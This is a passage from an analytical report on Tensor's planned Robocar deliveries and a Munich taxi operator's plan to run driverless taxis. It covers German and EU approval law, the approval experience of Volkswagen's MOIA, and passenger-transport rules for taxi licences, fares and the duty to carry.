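| When | First deliveries | Europe's place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Second half of 2026 | Among the launch markets | Automotive Dive |
| October 2025 | By the end of 2026 | Among the launch markets | Lyft |
| Later plan | After production starts in 2026, in the United Arab Emirates | After the United States, which would follow in early 2027 | Supercar Blondie |
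| December 2026 | Early 2027, in the United Arab Emirates | After the United States, no date | AutoPro |

Tensor missed the end of its original period for first deliveries by a few weeks or months, which 蕃新聞 fairly calls a slight delay. That is a respectable result for a car with this much new technology, provided that customers receive cars in early 2027.

European customers have lost more, because Tensor presented Europe in 2025 as one of three launch markets and now puts it last, with no date. Tensor has good reason to begin in the Emirates, where it has a partnership with two Abu Dhabi authorities to ease testing, regulation and later commercial use. Germany is only one country in the European market, so MTZ could wait a long time even if Tensor keeps to its new timetable. The test car for Taxi 40100 may reach Vienna sooner, but one test car is weak evidence about deliveries to fleets.

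The first deliveries may not show that Tensor can supply driverless taxis. A customer can drive a Robocar by hand, so Tensor could deliver cars before anyone has approved their Level 4 function. 蕃新聞 notes that using this function depends on permission in each place. News of deliveries in the Emirates would therefore be most informative if it included the number of cars and whether they may drive there without a human ready to take over.

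### The 8,000 reservations

Tensor says it has more than 8,000 reservations and letters of intent for the Robocar, but news reports differ on what the figure counts. The Vietnamese reports in AutoPro and VOV can be read as counting the reservations and letters themselves, while 凤凰网 and 蕃新聞 count vehicles. The figure is more likely to count vehicles. VOV says the interest comes from many businesses around the world, and businesses reserve cars in batches, while thousands of companies are unlikely to have each signed a letter.

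If so, GreenMobility's non-binding letter of intent may account for up to 2,000 of the 8,000 cars, a quarter of the total. A reservation can be firmer, particularly if the customer would lose a deposit by withdrawing. But Tensor's total combines reservations with letters that may not oblige anyone to buy, so it is better evidence of interest in the cars than of future sales.

Tensor's total probably includes MTZ's 500 cars. MTZ signed its letter on 27 October, almost six weeks before Tensor announced the total, and Tensor had good reason to include a letter it had just publicised. Counting MTZ and GreenMobility at their maximum and Lyft's "hundreds" at 999 gives about 3,500 cars. Other customers, such as the Turkish company Marti, would then have to account for at least 4,500 more.

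#### Lyft and the early cars

Lyft is probably MTZ's main competitor for the cars Tensor builds in its first months of production. Lyft announced its agreement with Tensor in October 2025, a year before MTZ signed, and wants to open its first market for Robocars in 2027. Its subsidiary Flexdrive has managed 15,000 vehicles, so Lyft could put several hundred cars into service quickly. Some of Lyft's cars are for North America, which Tensor plans to supply before the European Union.

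Lyft has reserved Tensor's cars through affiliates and "plans" to buy them, subject to regulatory approvals, but it warns investors that the outcome may differ from its plans. This is a weaker commitment than Claims Journal reports when it describes the deal as the first in which Lyft has committed to buying and running its own fleet. Uber and its partners have committed to at least 20,000 robotaxis from Lucid and Nuro, according to Claims Journal, but neither Lyft nor MTZ has announced a minimum purchase of Tensor's Robocar.

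MTZ's place in the delivery order could matter more to it than the date deliveries begin. Suppose VinFast built 100 Robocars a month from January 2027, and the first 700 went to customers in the Emirates (200) and Lyft (500). MTZ would receive its first cars in August 2027 and its last in December. If GreenMobility's 2,000 also came first, MTZ would have to wait until April 2029 for its first cars. Tensor will presumably divide each month's cars among several customers, and the monthly rate is only an assumption, but the example shows why MTZ should want a guaranteed delivery slot in any final contract.

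### Factory capacity and money

VinFast can build cars on a large scale. Electric Cars Report's *VinFast opens a new EV manufacturing plant in Vietnam* (2025) gives the designed capacity of its Hà Tĩnh factory as 200,000 vehicles a year. VinFast opened that factory less than seven months after construction began. The Robocar comes from a different factory, in Hai Phong, so the Hà Tĩnh figure only indicates the scale at which VinFast can build. The European target of 10,000 further cars in 24 months is 5,000 a year, or 2.5% of Hà Tĩnh's designed capacity.

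Pressing and welding enough bodies is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The computers and sensors, the time it takes to calibrate them, and demand are more likely to limit the number of finished cars. Tensor has gathered reservations and letters for 8,000 cars worldwide in the 16 months since the unveiling. Even if all those customers bought and were in Europe, Tensor would need another 2,000 buyers to meet the target for Europe alone.

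Someone also has to pay for the cars before they earn anything. Tensor has published no price, but if a Robocar cost $100,000 to build, building 5,000 a year would cost $500 million annually. Customers' deposits or a lender could cover part of that. Letters of intent bring in no cash, although having many of them may make a lender more willing to help. Tensor must also pay engineers to finish and maintain the software, and must support cars in at least three markets.

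Tensor is a private company, so unlike Lyft it does not have to publish regular accounts. MTZ can ask to see Tensor's accounts before it signs a contract. It can also ask who would keep the software running if Tensor ran out of money, and whether MTZ would get back what it had paid for cars that VinFast had not yet built.

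## Getting approval for driverless operation in Germany

Germany has had a law for driverless cars since 2021, but on 27 April 2026 no vehicle in the country held the operating permit that a driverless taxi needs. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal authority that approves vehicles, gave this information to the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, for its paper *Autonomes Fahren* (2026). MTZ and Tensor therefore plan to go through a procedure that nobody had completed by that date.

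The basic rules are in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act (StVG). They apply to cars that can drive without a human driver in a defined operating area, according to Gesetze im Internet, the government's online collection of laws. The details are in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), which came into force on 1 July 2022. Parliament last changed it in May 2026, according to the current text on Gesetze im Internet.

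| Step | Who applies | What the applicant must show | Who decides | Time so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating permit | Manufacturer (Tensor) | The car drives safely by itself and stops safely after a fault | KBA | No vehicle had one by 27 April 2026 |
| Approved operating area | Keeper (MTZ) | The car suits these roads, and MTZ has the staff and equipment | State authority, and the federal motorway company for motorways | Cannot precede the operating permit |
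| Registration | Keeper (MTZ) | Both approvals and liability insurance | Registration office | Cannot precede the other two |

MTZ also needs taxi licences, which come under a different law.

### The operating permit

The manufacturer applies for the operating permit. The Robocar's manufacturer would presumably be Tensor, since VinFast only builds the car under contract. Tensor would have to declare that the car meets the technical requirements, even as its parts age. It would also have to submit an operating manual, a safety concept, a plan to protect the car from hackers, a description of its functions and a catalogue of test scenarios.

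The KBA examines these documents and can ask for more. The federal cyber-security office helps review the protection against hackers. Tensor has to provide a car free of charge so that the KBA can check whether it has the promised protection.

Under the technical requirements, the car has to recognise emergency vehicles, roadworks, worn lane markings and police hand signals. Tensor would therefore have to show that the car can respond correctly to an officer waving traffic through a red light. When the car has to give way, the time to a collision with the other road user must stay above three seconds, unless Tensor can justify a smaller margin. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds.

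#### Safer than a human driver

The hardest requirement is probably that the tests must be able to show that the car is safer than human-driven cars. Showing this through test mileage alone would be slow. Suppose human drivers had one injury crash every two million kilometres. If the Robocar were no better, the probability of driving d kilometres without an injury crash would be e^(−d / 2,000,000), which falls to 5% at about six million kilometres. A test fleet of 50 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would need 600 days to cover that distance, and a single injury crash would lengthen the test.

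The procedure relies more on selected situations, which the KBA chooses from Tensor's catalogue of scenarios. Some tests must take place in real traffic. Testers may also deliberately cause faults or take the car to places it was not designed for. Causing faults is a much faster way to find out whether the backup steering works than waiting for a motor to fail. However, the procedure depends on the catalogue covering enough of what can happen on the road. Tensor would write the catalogue itself, but it has to justify the coverage to the KBA with data from actual driving or a similar form of validation.

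The ordinance sets no deadline for the KBA's decision.

#### After the permit

Tensor is not allowed to sell a car with a driverless function in Germany until it has the permit. Even if VinFast had 500 finished Robocars in Hai Phong, MTZ could not buy them and keep them in its depot until approval. Tensor might be able to deliver them earlier with the driverless function switched off. The KBA can approve the later activation of such functions, and a keeper is not allowed to activate them without that approval.

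Once the car has its permit, the KBA must approve any change to it before the changed car is used. This could be a problem for a car whose software comes by subscription, because Tensor will presumably want to update it often. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that the VDV, the association of German transport companies, wants no new review of the whole system for updates that only improve comfort. That exemption would not cover corrections to the driving software, which the KBA would have good reason to check. MTZ might have to keep its cars off the road, or accept restrictions, until the KBA finished its check.

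The KBA must revoke the permit if, for example, Tensor has withheld essential data or the KBA can no longer rule out a danger to people. It can also suspend the permit while it investigates. Because the 500 cars are identical, either decision would force all of them to stop driving at once. MTZ's taxis with drivers would then have to take over the bookings, which is a reason not to replace too many of those taxis too soon.

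### The approved operating area

The car's keeper (Halter) applies for approval of the operating area. Under German law, the keeper is the person or company that controls the car's use and pays for its operation, usually the owner. MTZ would probably be the keeper even if Tensor or a leasing company owned the cars.

MTZ would have to submit a digital map of the roads and describe what the cars will do there and under what conditions. It would also have to prove that the technical supervisor can deactivate the cars and approve manoeuvres at any time throughout the area. The authority then uses the car's operating permit to check whether the car can handle these roads. The service must not endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does. One approval can cover many identical cars, so MTZ would not need 500 separate ones for Munich.

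The authority can also prohibit the transport of passengers for an initial period. MTZ could therefore have to run its cars empty at first, even after it has the operating permit, approved area and vehicle registrations.

#### One city or several

Each German state decides which authority is responsible. Bavaria does so in section 19a of its ordinance on transport responsibilities (*ZustVVerk*, published by Gesetze Bayern). To operate in Munich, Hamburg and Cologne, MTZ would have to deal with authorities in three states. A 2024 study by the research institute Fraunhofer IAO found that companies fear procedures will differ between states. The federal transport ministry published common assessment guidelines in February 2024, but these are only recommendations.

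Approving trips to Munich Airport would involve more decisions than approving trips across the city centre. The state authority has to consult the municipalities concerned, and the federal motorway company decides on approval for the motorways it manages. If the company refused, MTZ could apply for a slower route on ordinary roads or leave airport trips to taxis with drivers.

The authority can ask an outside expert to assess the area. On 9 June 2026, the TÜV-Verband, the association of German vehicle inspection companies, showed in Berlin what a test drive for such an approval could look like, according to AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren*. The demonstration used EDGAR, a research car from the Technical University of Munich. The inspectors are evidently preparing for this work, but a demonstration with a research car gives little idea of how long a real application for a large city would take.

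#### Leaving the area

If a car uses its driverless function outside the approved area, the authority must revoke the approval. One wrong turn at a diversion could be enough. The car itself must therefore recognise the boundary and stop before it, even if MTZ's dispatch platform also checks the route.

### Registration

MTZ can register the cars once it has the other two approvals. The registration office needs to see both approvals and proof of liability insurance. It enters the approvals in each car's registration certificate and notes there that the driverless function is restricted to the approved area.

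A car's registration depends on having an approved operating area for as long as the car is in service. If the area approval ends, MTZ has to take the cars off the road without delay. The rule makes no exception for cars that a person can drive by hand, so MTZ may not be able to use the Robocars as ordinary taxis without an approved area. A buyer of a used Robocar would also need an approved operating area before registering it in their own name, which could make it harder for MTZ to sell its cars if the service failed.

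### Duties during operation

#### The safe stop

A driverless car must be able to stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights. The legal term for this is the minimal-risk condition. The car must do this when it reaches the limits of its abilities or operating area, when a fault affects the driving function, or when it could only continue by breaking a traffic rule. The technical supervisor and the passengers must also be able to trigger a safe stop at any time.

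If a van were blocking a narrow Munich street and the Robocar could only pass it by crossing a solid line, the car would have to stop, send the technical supervisor data about the situation and suggest a manoeuvre. The supervisor could approve the manoeuvre or choose another. The car must also check the supervisor's choice and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. Responsibility for the manoeuvre therefore remains largely with the software, even when a human has given permission.

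German law also requires the Robocar to stop safely if it loses the radio link to its supervisor, even though its computers can drive without a mobile signal. A car with no fault could therefore stop in a tunnel on Munich's ring road if coverage there is poor. MTZ would have to check the mobile coverage on every road in its application, and Tensor could reduce the risk by using more than one mobile network.

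After a fault that forces the car to stop, it may only continue to a safe place at walking pace. The supervisor then has to find out why the car stopped and document the result before the car may leave the minimal-risk condition. If the cause was a defect, a person has to drive the car manually until it is repaired. The Robocar's folding steering wheel is an advantage here, because a vehicle without a driver's seat may only be moved manually at walking pace, for example by remote control from no more than six metres away. MTZ will still need staff who can reach a stranded car quickly. If the car endangers traffic, they have to remove it at once and investigate later.

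Since 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed remote driving, in which a person controls the car from a distance. This differs from technical supervision, and MTZ would also have to meet the ordinance's rules if it wanted to bring cars back to the depot by remote driving.

#### The technical supervisor

The technical supervisor must be a person, so MTZ can't give the job to software or to Tensor as a company. The supervisor needs a driving licence, training from the manufacturer, a clean enough record, and a degree or state technician's qualification in a subject such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering. An experienced taxi driver without such a degree or qualification could not take the job.

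However, with MTZ's agreement, the supervisor may use other suitable people who have at least three years of professional experience in transport or the motor trade. They need training from Tensor at least once a year, ending with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. MTZ's dispatchers and some of its drivers could well qualify. The ordinance sets no fixed number of cars per supervisor, so one person could watch many cars if the cars rarely need help.

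#### Maintenance

MTZ would have to check every car each day before it starts work. The check begins with a test drive to activate the systems, and then covers the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, suspension, sensors and other safety equipment. Each car would also need a full inspection according to Tensor's manual every 90 days and an official roadworthiness inspection every six months. For 500 cars, that means five to six full inspections a day on average and about 1,000 official inspections a year.

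The people responsible for this work must be master mechanics or have a comparable technical qualification with at least three years of experience, and Tensor has to train them. The Fraunhofer study reports that companies consider the required qualifications for maintenance and supervision too high. They have an economic interest in lower requirements, but their objection is partly valid for simple tasks such as checking tyres. The requirement seems reasonable for faults in a lidar or a steering backup, since there is no driver to notice a missed defect on the next trip.

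#### Data and liability

As keeper, MTZ would have to store data about events such as accidents, near misses and interventions by the supervisor. Under section 1g of the Road Traffic Act, these data include the car's position, speed and software version, and the KBA can request them. Tensor must build the car so that it can record the data, and must plan how to protect them.

Who pays after a crash could depend on the data. MTZ is liable as keeper even if it did nothing wrong, and an injured person can claim directly from its insurer. The limit for injuries is €10 million, twice the usual amount. The insurer can try to recover the money from Tensor, but it would have to prove a fault in complex software, possibly without full access to the data. A new European directive treats software as a product and makes some claims easier to prove. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into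 national law. MTZ should still settle access to the data in its contract with Tensor before the first accident.

#### What this would mean for a private buyer

| Duty | In the MTZ plan | For a private buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the car's safety and getting changes approved | Tensor | Tensor |
| Applying for an operating area | MTZ | The owner |
| Daily check and 90-day inspection | MTZ, with staff whom Tensor trains | The owner, with a qualified person |
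| Technical supervision | A person whom MTZ appoints and Tensor trains | The owner if qualified, otherwise someone they appoint |
| Rooms and computer systems for supervision | MTZ | The owner |
| Storing operating data | MTZ | The owner |

These rules suit a fleet much better than a private owner. An owner who wanted to sleep on the way to work would need an approved operating area, a daily inspection and an engineer who could intervene during the trip, which hardly anyone would arrange alone. Without these, the owner could probably drive the Robocar only manually or with Level 2 assistance, provided that the car had ordinary approval and the driverless function was switched off.

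A company could take over most of the work for private owners, and this may be MTZ's role in private sales. MTZ and Tensor want to explore such sales in Germany, and MTZ would already have supervisors, trained mechanics and an operating area for its taxis. It could offer these services to owners in Munich for a monthly fee. The companies have announced no such service, and each owner would still have duties as keeper, but this is the most plausible way for a taxi company to help sell private cars.

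The promise that a private owner's records stay on the vehicle would also need an exception, because an owner who uses the driverless function must give the KBA the data the law requires.

### Permission for tests

Companies can test driverless technology on German roads before they have an operating permit, but the vehicle's keeper must first get a test permission from the KBA under section 1i of the Road Traffic Act. The permission normally lasts up to four years, and the KBA extends it by two years at a time if the conditions are still met and the tests have gone well. By April 2026 the KBA had approved about 250 test vehicles for Level 3 or Level 4 functions.

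A test permission for a driverless function is much easier to get because a technical supervisor has to be on site, watch constantly and be able to override the system. In most current projects, this person is the safety driver. The applicant presents a development plan and describes the functions under test. The KBA can exempt the car from many of the rules for driverless cars, and it does not have to conclude that the car is safer than a human driver.

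A successful test still produces data for the operating permit and can show which streets are difficult. But a passenger may notice little difference between a test car that could soon drive alone and one whose safety driver has to prevent a crash every week. Announcements that a company "has approval for Level 4" are therefore worth reading closely.

The two approvals are easy to confuse. On 3 December 2025 the KBA's president, Richard Damm, handed over a "road approval" under the AFGBV for the self-driving shuttle RAION in Braunschweig, according to TU Braunschweig's *Level 4 RAION shuttle receives road approval* (2025). Less than five months later, the KBA said that no vehicle had a Level 4 operating permit. RAION most likely received a test permission, which the same ordinance also covers. The university had been working on the approval since 2023, so even this step can take about two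 years.

To qualify for testing, a car must first have ordinary approval and then be modified to add automated driving. Tensor may find this awkward, because the condition suits a converted van better than a Robocar, which leaves the factory with all its sensors. Tensor could perhaps meet the condition by installing the driving software afterwards, if the KBA accepts that as a modification.

### The European route

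Tensor could also apply for a European type approval under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the automated driving systems of Level 4 vehicles. This approval is valid throughout the EU, so it would save Tensor from repeating much of the work in each of the several countries where it wants to sell to fleets.

The regulation explicitly covers dual-mode vehicles, which have a driver's seat and can drive either manually or fully automatically. The Robocar appears to be one. A dual-mode vehicle may switch modes only when stationary. An owner on the way to Munich Airport could not unfold the steering wheel while approaching the boundary of the operating area, and would have to stop and do so before joining the motorway. The rule matters less for MTZ, because its employees can take over in a depot or at the kerb.

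#### The limit of 1,500 cars

The main disadvantage is that driverless cars can get EU type approval only as a small series, which is limited to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year across the EU. In 2022 the European Commission justified the limit by citing the technical difficulties and the small number of vehicles the industry expected to build. It planned to develop rules for larger series by July 2024, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages still gave the limit as 1,500 at the end of May 2026.

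MTZ's 500 cars would fit within the limit, although they would use a third of a year's allowance. The target of 10,000 further cars in Europe within 24 months would exceed it, because two years' allowance comes to 3,000 cars, including MTZ's 500 and any that GreenMobility or Lyft put on the road in the EU. Even with buyers for all 10,000, Tensor would need a higher limit, separate national permits or many customers outside the EU.

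The industry association Bitkom and the supplier Continental both want approval for large series. In February 2026, Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* also proposed simpler approvals, fewer duplicate checks and clearer responsibilities in the German procedure. These changes would help Tensor and its competitors equally.

#### European approval and German roads

A European type approval alone would not let MTZ start operating in Munich. Under the European regulation, the manufacturer shows that the vehicle is safe in the area it was designed for, but German law still requires a separate approval of the operating area. MTZ would also have to clarify which documents the authority accepts. The ordinance requires the area application to include a KBA operating permit or a foreign permit that the KBA has recognised as equivalent, and does not mention a European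 type approval by name.

Tensor could also seek approval for driverless operation of the Robocar under the national law of another country in the EU or the European Economic Area. MTZ could then ask the KBA to treat that permit as equal to a German one, provided the foreign authority had applied an equally strict standard. Denmark might be a candidate because of Tensor's letter with GreenMobility.

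United Nations rules are less useful so far. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems, which need a human ready to take over, so approval under it would not help a taxi without a driver. The KBA has approved two such systems, one from Mercedes-Benz and one from BMW. The UN Economic Commission for Europe is working on broader common rules for automated driving. These could spare Tensor some repeated testing when it sells the same car on several continents, but MTZ would still need an operating area.

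### How far MOIA has come

The experience of Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA is probably the best guide to how long approval takes in practice. MOIA wants to run shared driverless rides with the ID. Buzz AD, an electric van with 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars. Mobileye supplies the van's automated driving system.

In Hamburg, MOIA and the city's transport company Hochbahn have been working since October 2023 on Alike, a €52 million project half funded by the federal government. In June 2025, MOIA presented the production version of its van and said it planned full certification for driverless operation in the EU and the United States (MOIA, 2025). The first test vans reached public roads in Berlin in October 2025, according to MOIA's *Here We Go! Autonomous Shuttles for Berlin* (2025).

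MOIA then opened rides in Hamburg on 15 July 2026 to selected people who had registered in advance, as trend's *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen* (2026) reports. Popa's *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (2026) says the rides are free and have a safety operator on board. By 3 December more than 1,000 people could book rides, but the vans still had safety drivers. Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet* adds that the project was due to end in October but will now run until the end of June 2027.

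MOIA had therefore spent more than three years on the project without starting a driverless service. A spokesperson said the tests were going to plan, and an extension doesn't have to mean that anything went wrong. But the expected start of series production has moved from 2026 to 2027. The earlier date comes from Particle News' *Volkswagen gears up for 2027 rollout of ID Buzz AD autonomous shuttles*, a news aggregator's summary and so not the strongest source, which also gave the end of 2026 for Level 4 approval. Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026) gave the later date in September 2026. It is unclear how far the KBA has got with approving the van.

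Hochbahn is equally cautious in its own part of the project, which uses vehicles from another manufacturer, Holon, and has clearance for trips with test groups. Its employees are due to ride first, from January 2027 if all goes well, followed by selected customers.

If Tensor began work in Germany in January 2027 and needed as long as Alike has taken so far, it would still have safety drivers in its cars in early 2030. This rough comparison may be too pessimistic. Alike began before Volkswagen had a production version of its van, while Tensor already has a car in production. The KBA will also have more experience by the time it examines the Robocar. But Volkswagen knows the German authorities well, has a large development budget and received public money for the project. Tensor has none of these advantages in Germany, though MTZ's contacts might make up for some of them.

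### Tensor's own approval

No one, including Tensor, held a German operating permit in late April 2026. When Tensor signed the letter with MTZ six months later, the plan still depended on Level 4 approval. It is unclear whether Tensor has applied for an operating permit or a test permission in Germany, or for a type approval anywhere in the EU.

An application could remain confidential, but a test permission would be easier to spot because the KBA publishes a list of the companies that hold one. If Tensor or MTZ appeared on the list, that company could begin testing Robocars in Germany with a safety driver, and the test data could support the application for an operating permit.

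## Running driverless cars in a taxi business

Taxi drivers also load suitcases, take the fare and notice when a passenger has fallen ill. If MTZ removes the driver, it has to give each of these jobs to someone else. MTZ would run the service and Tensor would supply the driving software, but the companies have not published how they would divide the work in more detail. German law and the driverless services already running in other countries give a fairly good idea of who would do the rest.

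### One trip from booking to payment

When a customer phones MTZ to book a taxi, a dispatcher enters the trip and MTZ's dispatch platform looks for a free car. In the existing driverless services described in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026), the fleet software then chooses a suitable pick-up point. Before it accepts the trip, it checks that the start, destination, route and weather all fall within the operational design domain.

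At MTZ, checking whether a driverless car can take a booking would probably involve both companies' systems. The dispatch platform has the booking and the position of every taxi, but only Tensor's software can determine whether the rain is too heavy for the car. If it is, the platform should send a taxi with a driver. The dispatcher also has to ask about luggage, wheelchairs and the number of passengers, because there is no driver to sort these out at the kerb.

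The woman may have to walk a little, because a Robocar should not double-park for a moment as a driver might. If she called from a landline and has no app to unlock the car, the dispatcher could give her a code. The car drives itself, and the technical supervisor steps in only if it needs help. She then pays by card or through an account. MTZ would need another arrangement for passengers who pay cash, and for patients who give the driver a form because their health insurer pays. After the trip the car takes its next booking or returns to the depot, where staff clean, charge and inspect it.

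| Situation | What a driver does today | Who would act without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy luggage | Lifts it into the boot | The passenger, unless MTZ sends a taxi with a driver |
| Disabled passenger | Comes to the door, helps with the seat belt | A driver in another taxi, or a helper |
| Lost property | Finds it and calls the dispatch centre | Depot staff, after an alert from a camera or the owner |
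| Blocked street | Turns round or asks someone to move a van | The car and the supervisor, then a roadside team |
| Sudden illness | Calls an ambulance or drives to a hospital | The supervisor |
| Threatening passenger | Refuses the trip or calls the police | MTZ's control room |
| Software fault | Takes the car to a workshop | The supervisor first, then Tensor's support |

Illness is probably the hardest of these to handle from a distance. A passenger with chest pain can call for help or trigger a safe stop, after which the supervisor must contact the people in the car immediately. If a passenger is unconscious and can't do either, cabin cameras might detect the problem, but only if MTZ can use them during the trip, which many passengers would dislike. Stopping may also be the wrong response when a hospital is two minutes away. MTZ would have to agree on a procedure with the emergency services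 before the first driverless trip.

Requests for help will also come in bursts. If 500 cars each made 20 trips a day and one trip in 100 needed three minutes of remote help, that would be only five hours of work a day. But if sudden snow stopped 50 cars at once and five people were on duty, the last car would wait 27 minutes for help. MTZ therefore has to plan for enough control room and roadside staff to handle bad evenings, even though they will have little to do on most evenings.

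Tensor's support also needs to be available around the clock. A local mechanic can change a sensor, but probably cannot find out why a software update makes every car hesitate at tram stops. Tensor's headquarters is in San José, where it is eleven at night when it is eight in the morning in Munich.

### Taxi law without a driver

Even with an approved car, MTZ would need a licence under the Passenger Transport Act (PBefG) to carry paying passengers, and the Act attaches duties to that licence. Under the text in Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Personenbeförderungsgesetz (PBefG)* (2023), the licence holder must operate in its own name, on its own responsibility and for its own account. MTZ would therefore need to hold the taxi licences, while Tensor could remain a supplier.

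#### Licences and Munich's limit

The Act sets no national limit on the number of taxis, but a local authority must refuse new licences if more taxis would threaten the functioning of the local taxi trade. Munich has traditionally limited taxi numbers on this basis, unlike Berlin and Hamburg. It is unclear how many new licences the city would grant MTZ today, or whether it would treat driverless taxis differently.

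If the Robocars replaced taxis that MTZ already runs, a limit would hardly affect the plan. To add several hundred cars, MTZ would need to get new licences or buy other taxi businesses. It cannot buy licences on their own, because under the Act their rights and duties can pass to a new owner only with the whole business or a substantial, separable part of it.

A buyer must then start operating by a deadline. The City of Munich's *Commencement of operations of a taxi or hire car company* requires an approved transfer, a vehicle registered as a taxi at the company's registered office, full taxi equipment and an inspection report. If MTZ bought a business with 50 licences while the KBA was still examining the Robocar, it could miss the deadline unless it used ordinary taxis in the meantime.

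MTZ's Munich licences would not cover other cities. A taxi company may keep taxis waiting for customers only in the municipality where it has its place of business, so MTZ would need premises and licences in Hamburg or Cologne before it could run a taxi service there.

#### The duty to carry

A taxi company must carry anyone who meets the conditions of carriage, even if the trip is unprofitable, if it can do so with the vehicles it normally uses and nothing beyond its control prevents the trip. The duty applies only within the area for which the authority has set fares, according to a Bundestag bill whose wording on this point is now in section 47 of the Act.

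The fare area may differ from the area where driverless cars are approved to operate. If only the fare area included the airport, MTZ would still have to take passengers there, so it would need to send a taxi with a driver. This is harder at a taxi rank, because the passenger may already be sitting in the Robocar.

The same section forbids companies from renting out taxis for customers to drive. A passenger with a driving licence therefore could not unfold the steering wheel at the edge of the area and drive on to the airport, even if MTZ and its insurer agreed.

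Carrying wheelchair users is a particular problem for a large driverless fleet. For companies with 20 or more taxis, the Act sets a guideline of 5% accessible vehicles, which would be 25 in a fleet of 500. Buying cars with ramps would not be enough, because someone has to fasten the wheelchair, and so far the driver has done that. Taxi Times reported that a Munich taxi company that bought electric taxis with wheelchair ramps trained its staff thoroughly before using them.

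#### The duty to operate

MTZ must also keep its licensed service running. States can set the details of this duty, for example on standby services and telephone bookings. Taxi Times' *Betriebspflicht Papiertiger oder feiner kleiner Unterschied* found only one court that had examined the duty closely, the higher regional court in Celle in 2017. A customer had tried to book a six-seat taxi for 1:30 a.m., and the company had refused because it already had other bookings. The customer alleged a breach of the duty to carry, and a local court agreed before the case reached Celle.

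A dispatch platform that automatically refuses trips could cause many such disputes. A fleet-wide software fault would be more serious, because it could take hundreds of licensed taxis out of service at once. The authority can release a company from the duty if the company cannot fulfil it, but MTZ would have to apply. These risks are another reason to keep some ordinary taxis and drivers, at least for hospital trips and other urgent bookings.

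#### Regulated fares

Munich sets its taxi fares, so MTZ could not freely undercut other taxis or charge more when demand is high. Taxi Times reported that the city had raised fares because the minimum wage and energy costs had risen. Driverless taxis would weaken the case for raising fares when wages rise. If they became common, the city might introduce a lower fare for them, and MTZ would have to pass some of its savings on to passengers.

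A taxi must normally take the shortest route unless the passenger asks for another. A Robocar might have to detour around a street outside its operating area, and with an ordinary meter the passenger would pay for the extra distance. The Act allows cities to permit fixed prices for trips booked in advance, which would avoid the problem.

#### Rules written for drivers

Some rules, such as the requirement for a special driving licence to carry passengers, no longer apply when nobody drives. A driver who takes over at the depot and then picks up a customer would still need that licence. Other duties pass from the driver to the company. MTZ must still deal with lost property and decide whether to refuse a dangerous passenger, but it has to do so through cameras, staff and written procedures. Waiting for customers at the airport may also need a new arrangement, since Taxi Times describes access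 cards there that drivers top up.

Where a rule does not fit, the authority can allow exceptions for up to five years to test a new type of transport or vehicle. It decides case by case, and the exception must not conflict with the public interest in transport. MTZ could use such an exception to start without, say, a conventional meter. Basing a fleet of 500 cars on one would be risky, because the cars might well outlast it.

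### Why taxi companies want to run the cars

Tensor promises in the title of its press release to put taxi operators "at the Center" of autonomous mobility in Germany. Operators fear the alternative, a platform such as Uber that owns the app and the customer relationship and can treat the companies that run the cars as interchangeable. *Taxi und Mietwagen gehören zusammen* (Rittelmeyer, 2026) reports that several hundred taxi drivers protested against such platforms in Frankfurt on 1 July 2025. Taxi companies complain of unfair competition from cheaper rides, and some large cities are introducing minimum prices for the platforms.

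MTZ already has much of what a driverless service needs to operate locally, including a dispatch platform, customers and experience of keeping taxis on the road at night. Its staff also know things that a software company in California would have to learn or pay someone to provide, such as which hospital entrance is open on a Sunday and where people wait after a concert.

The data are valuable for a similar reason. If MTZ knows that a clinic needs 30 taxis every weekday at four, it can place cars nearby and offer the clinic a contract. A platform with the same records could offer the contract itself and hire the cheapest fleet. MTZ's name on the car also helps, because a satisfied passenger will call MTZ again.

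The Act gives operators some protection. A company that has organisational and contractual control of both the booking and the trip counts as the carrier and needs its own licence. The Act also prohibits corporate structures that serve to evade the duties it imposes. If Tensor set the prices, chose the passengers and kept the revenue while MTZ was the operator in name only, the authority could question whether MTZ was really running the taxis.

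An earlier plan for Munich gave the technology supplier a much larger role. In 2021, Mobileye and the car-rental company SIXT announced driverless rides in the city for 2022 (Mobileye, 2021). Mobileye was to own the fleet while SIXT maintained and operated it, TaxiPoint reported. Passengers could have booked through SIXT's app or through Moovit, which belonged to Mobileye's parent company, Intel. Under its plan, MTZ would keep bookings in its own channels, but SIXT would have carried less risk than MTZ if the cars proved worthless.

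#### Weak points in the argument

MTZ has advantages, but they are easy to overestimate. A tourist at the main station who already has Uber may never open MTZ's app, and other providers dominate taxi ordering even among locals. MTZ's best protection against competitors is probably its regular customers, such as hotels, clinics and companies with accounts. It would lack those customers and the local knowledge in a new city.

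Competitors may not need taxi licences either. Uber's partners in Germany typically use hire-car licences, which impose no duty to carry passengers and no fixed taxi fares, although the cars have to return to base between bookings. The transport association VSPV warns in taxi heute's *PBefG-Novelle* that customers can hardly tell taxis and hire cars apart, and wants Parliament to strengthen the taxi's special status before a court decides the matter. The mobility researcher Andreas Knie told Rittelmeyer that he wants the two trades merged instead. A merger would leave taxi licence holders with less protection against platforms.

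MTZ would have to share some of its data. The 2023 text of the Act requires taxi companies other than sole traders to send a national data hub basic details of their service, such as area, hours and prices, along with live availability and the fares they actually charge. The hub may pass such data to other providers of on-demand transport, with limits to protect individual passengers. Customer names and accounts would stay with MTZ, but a competitor could learn something about when MTZ's taxis are busy.

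### Dependence on Tensor

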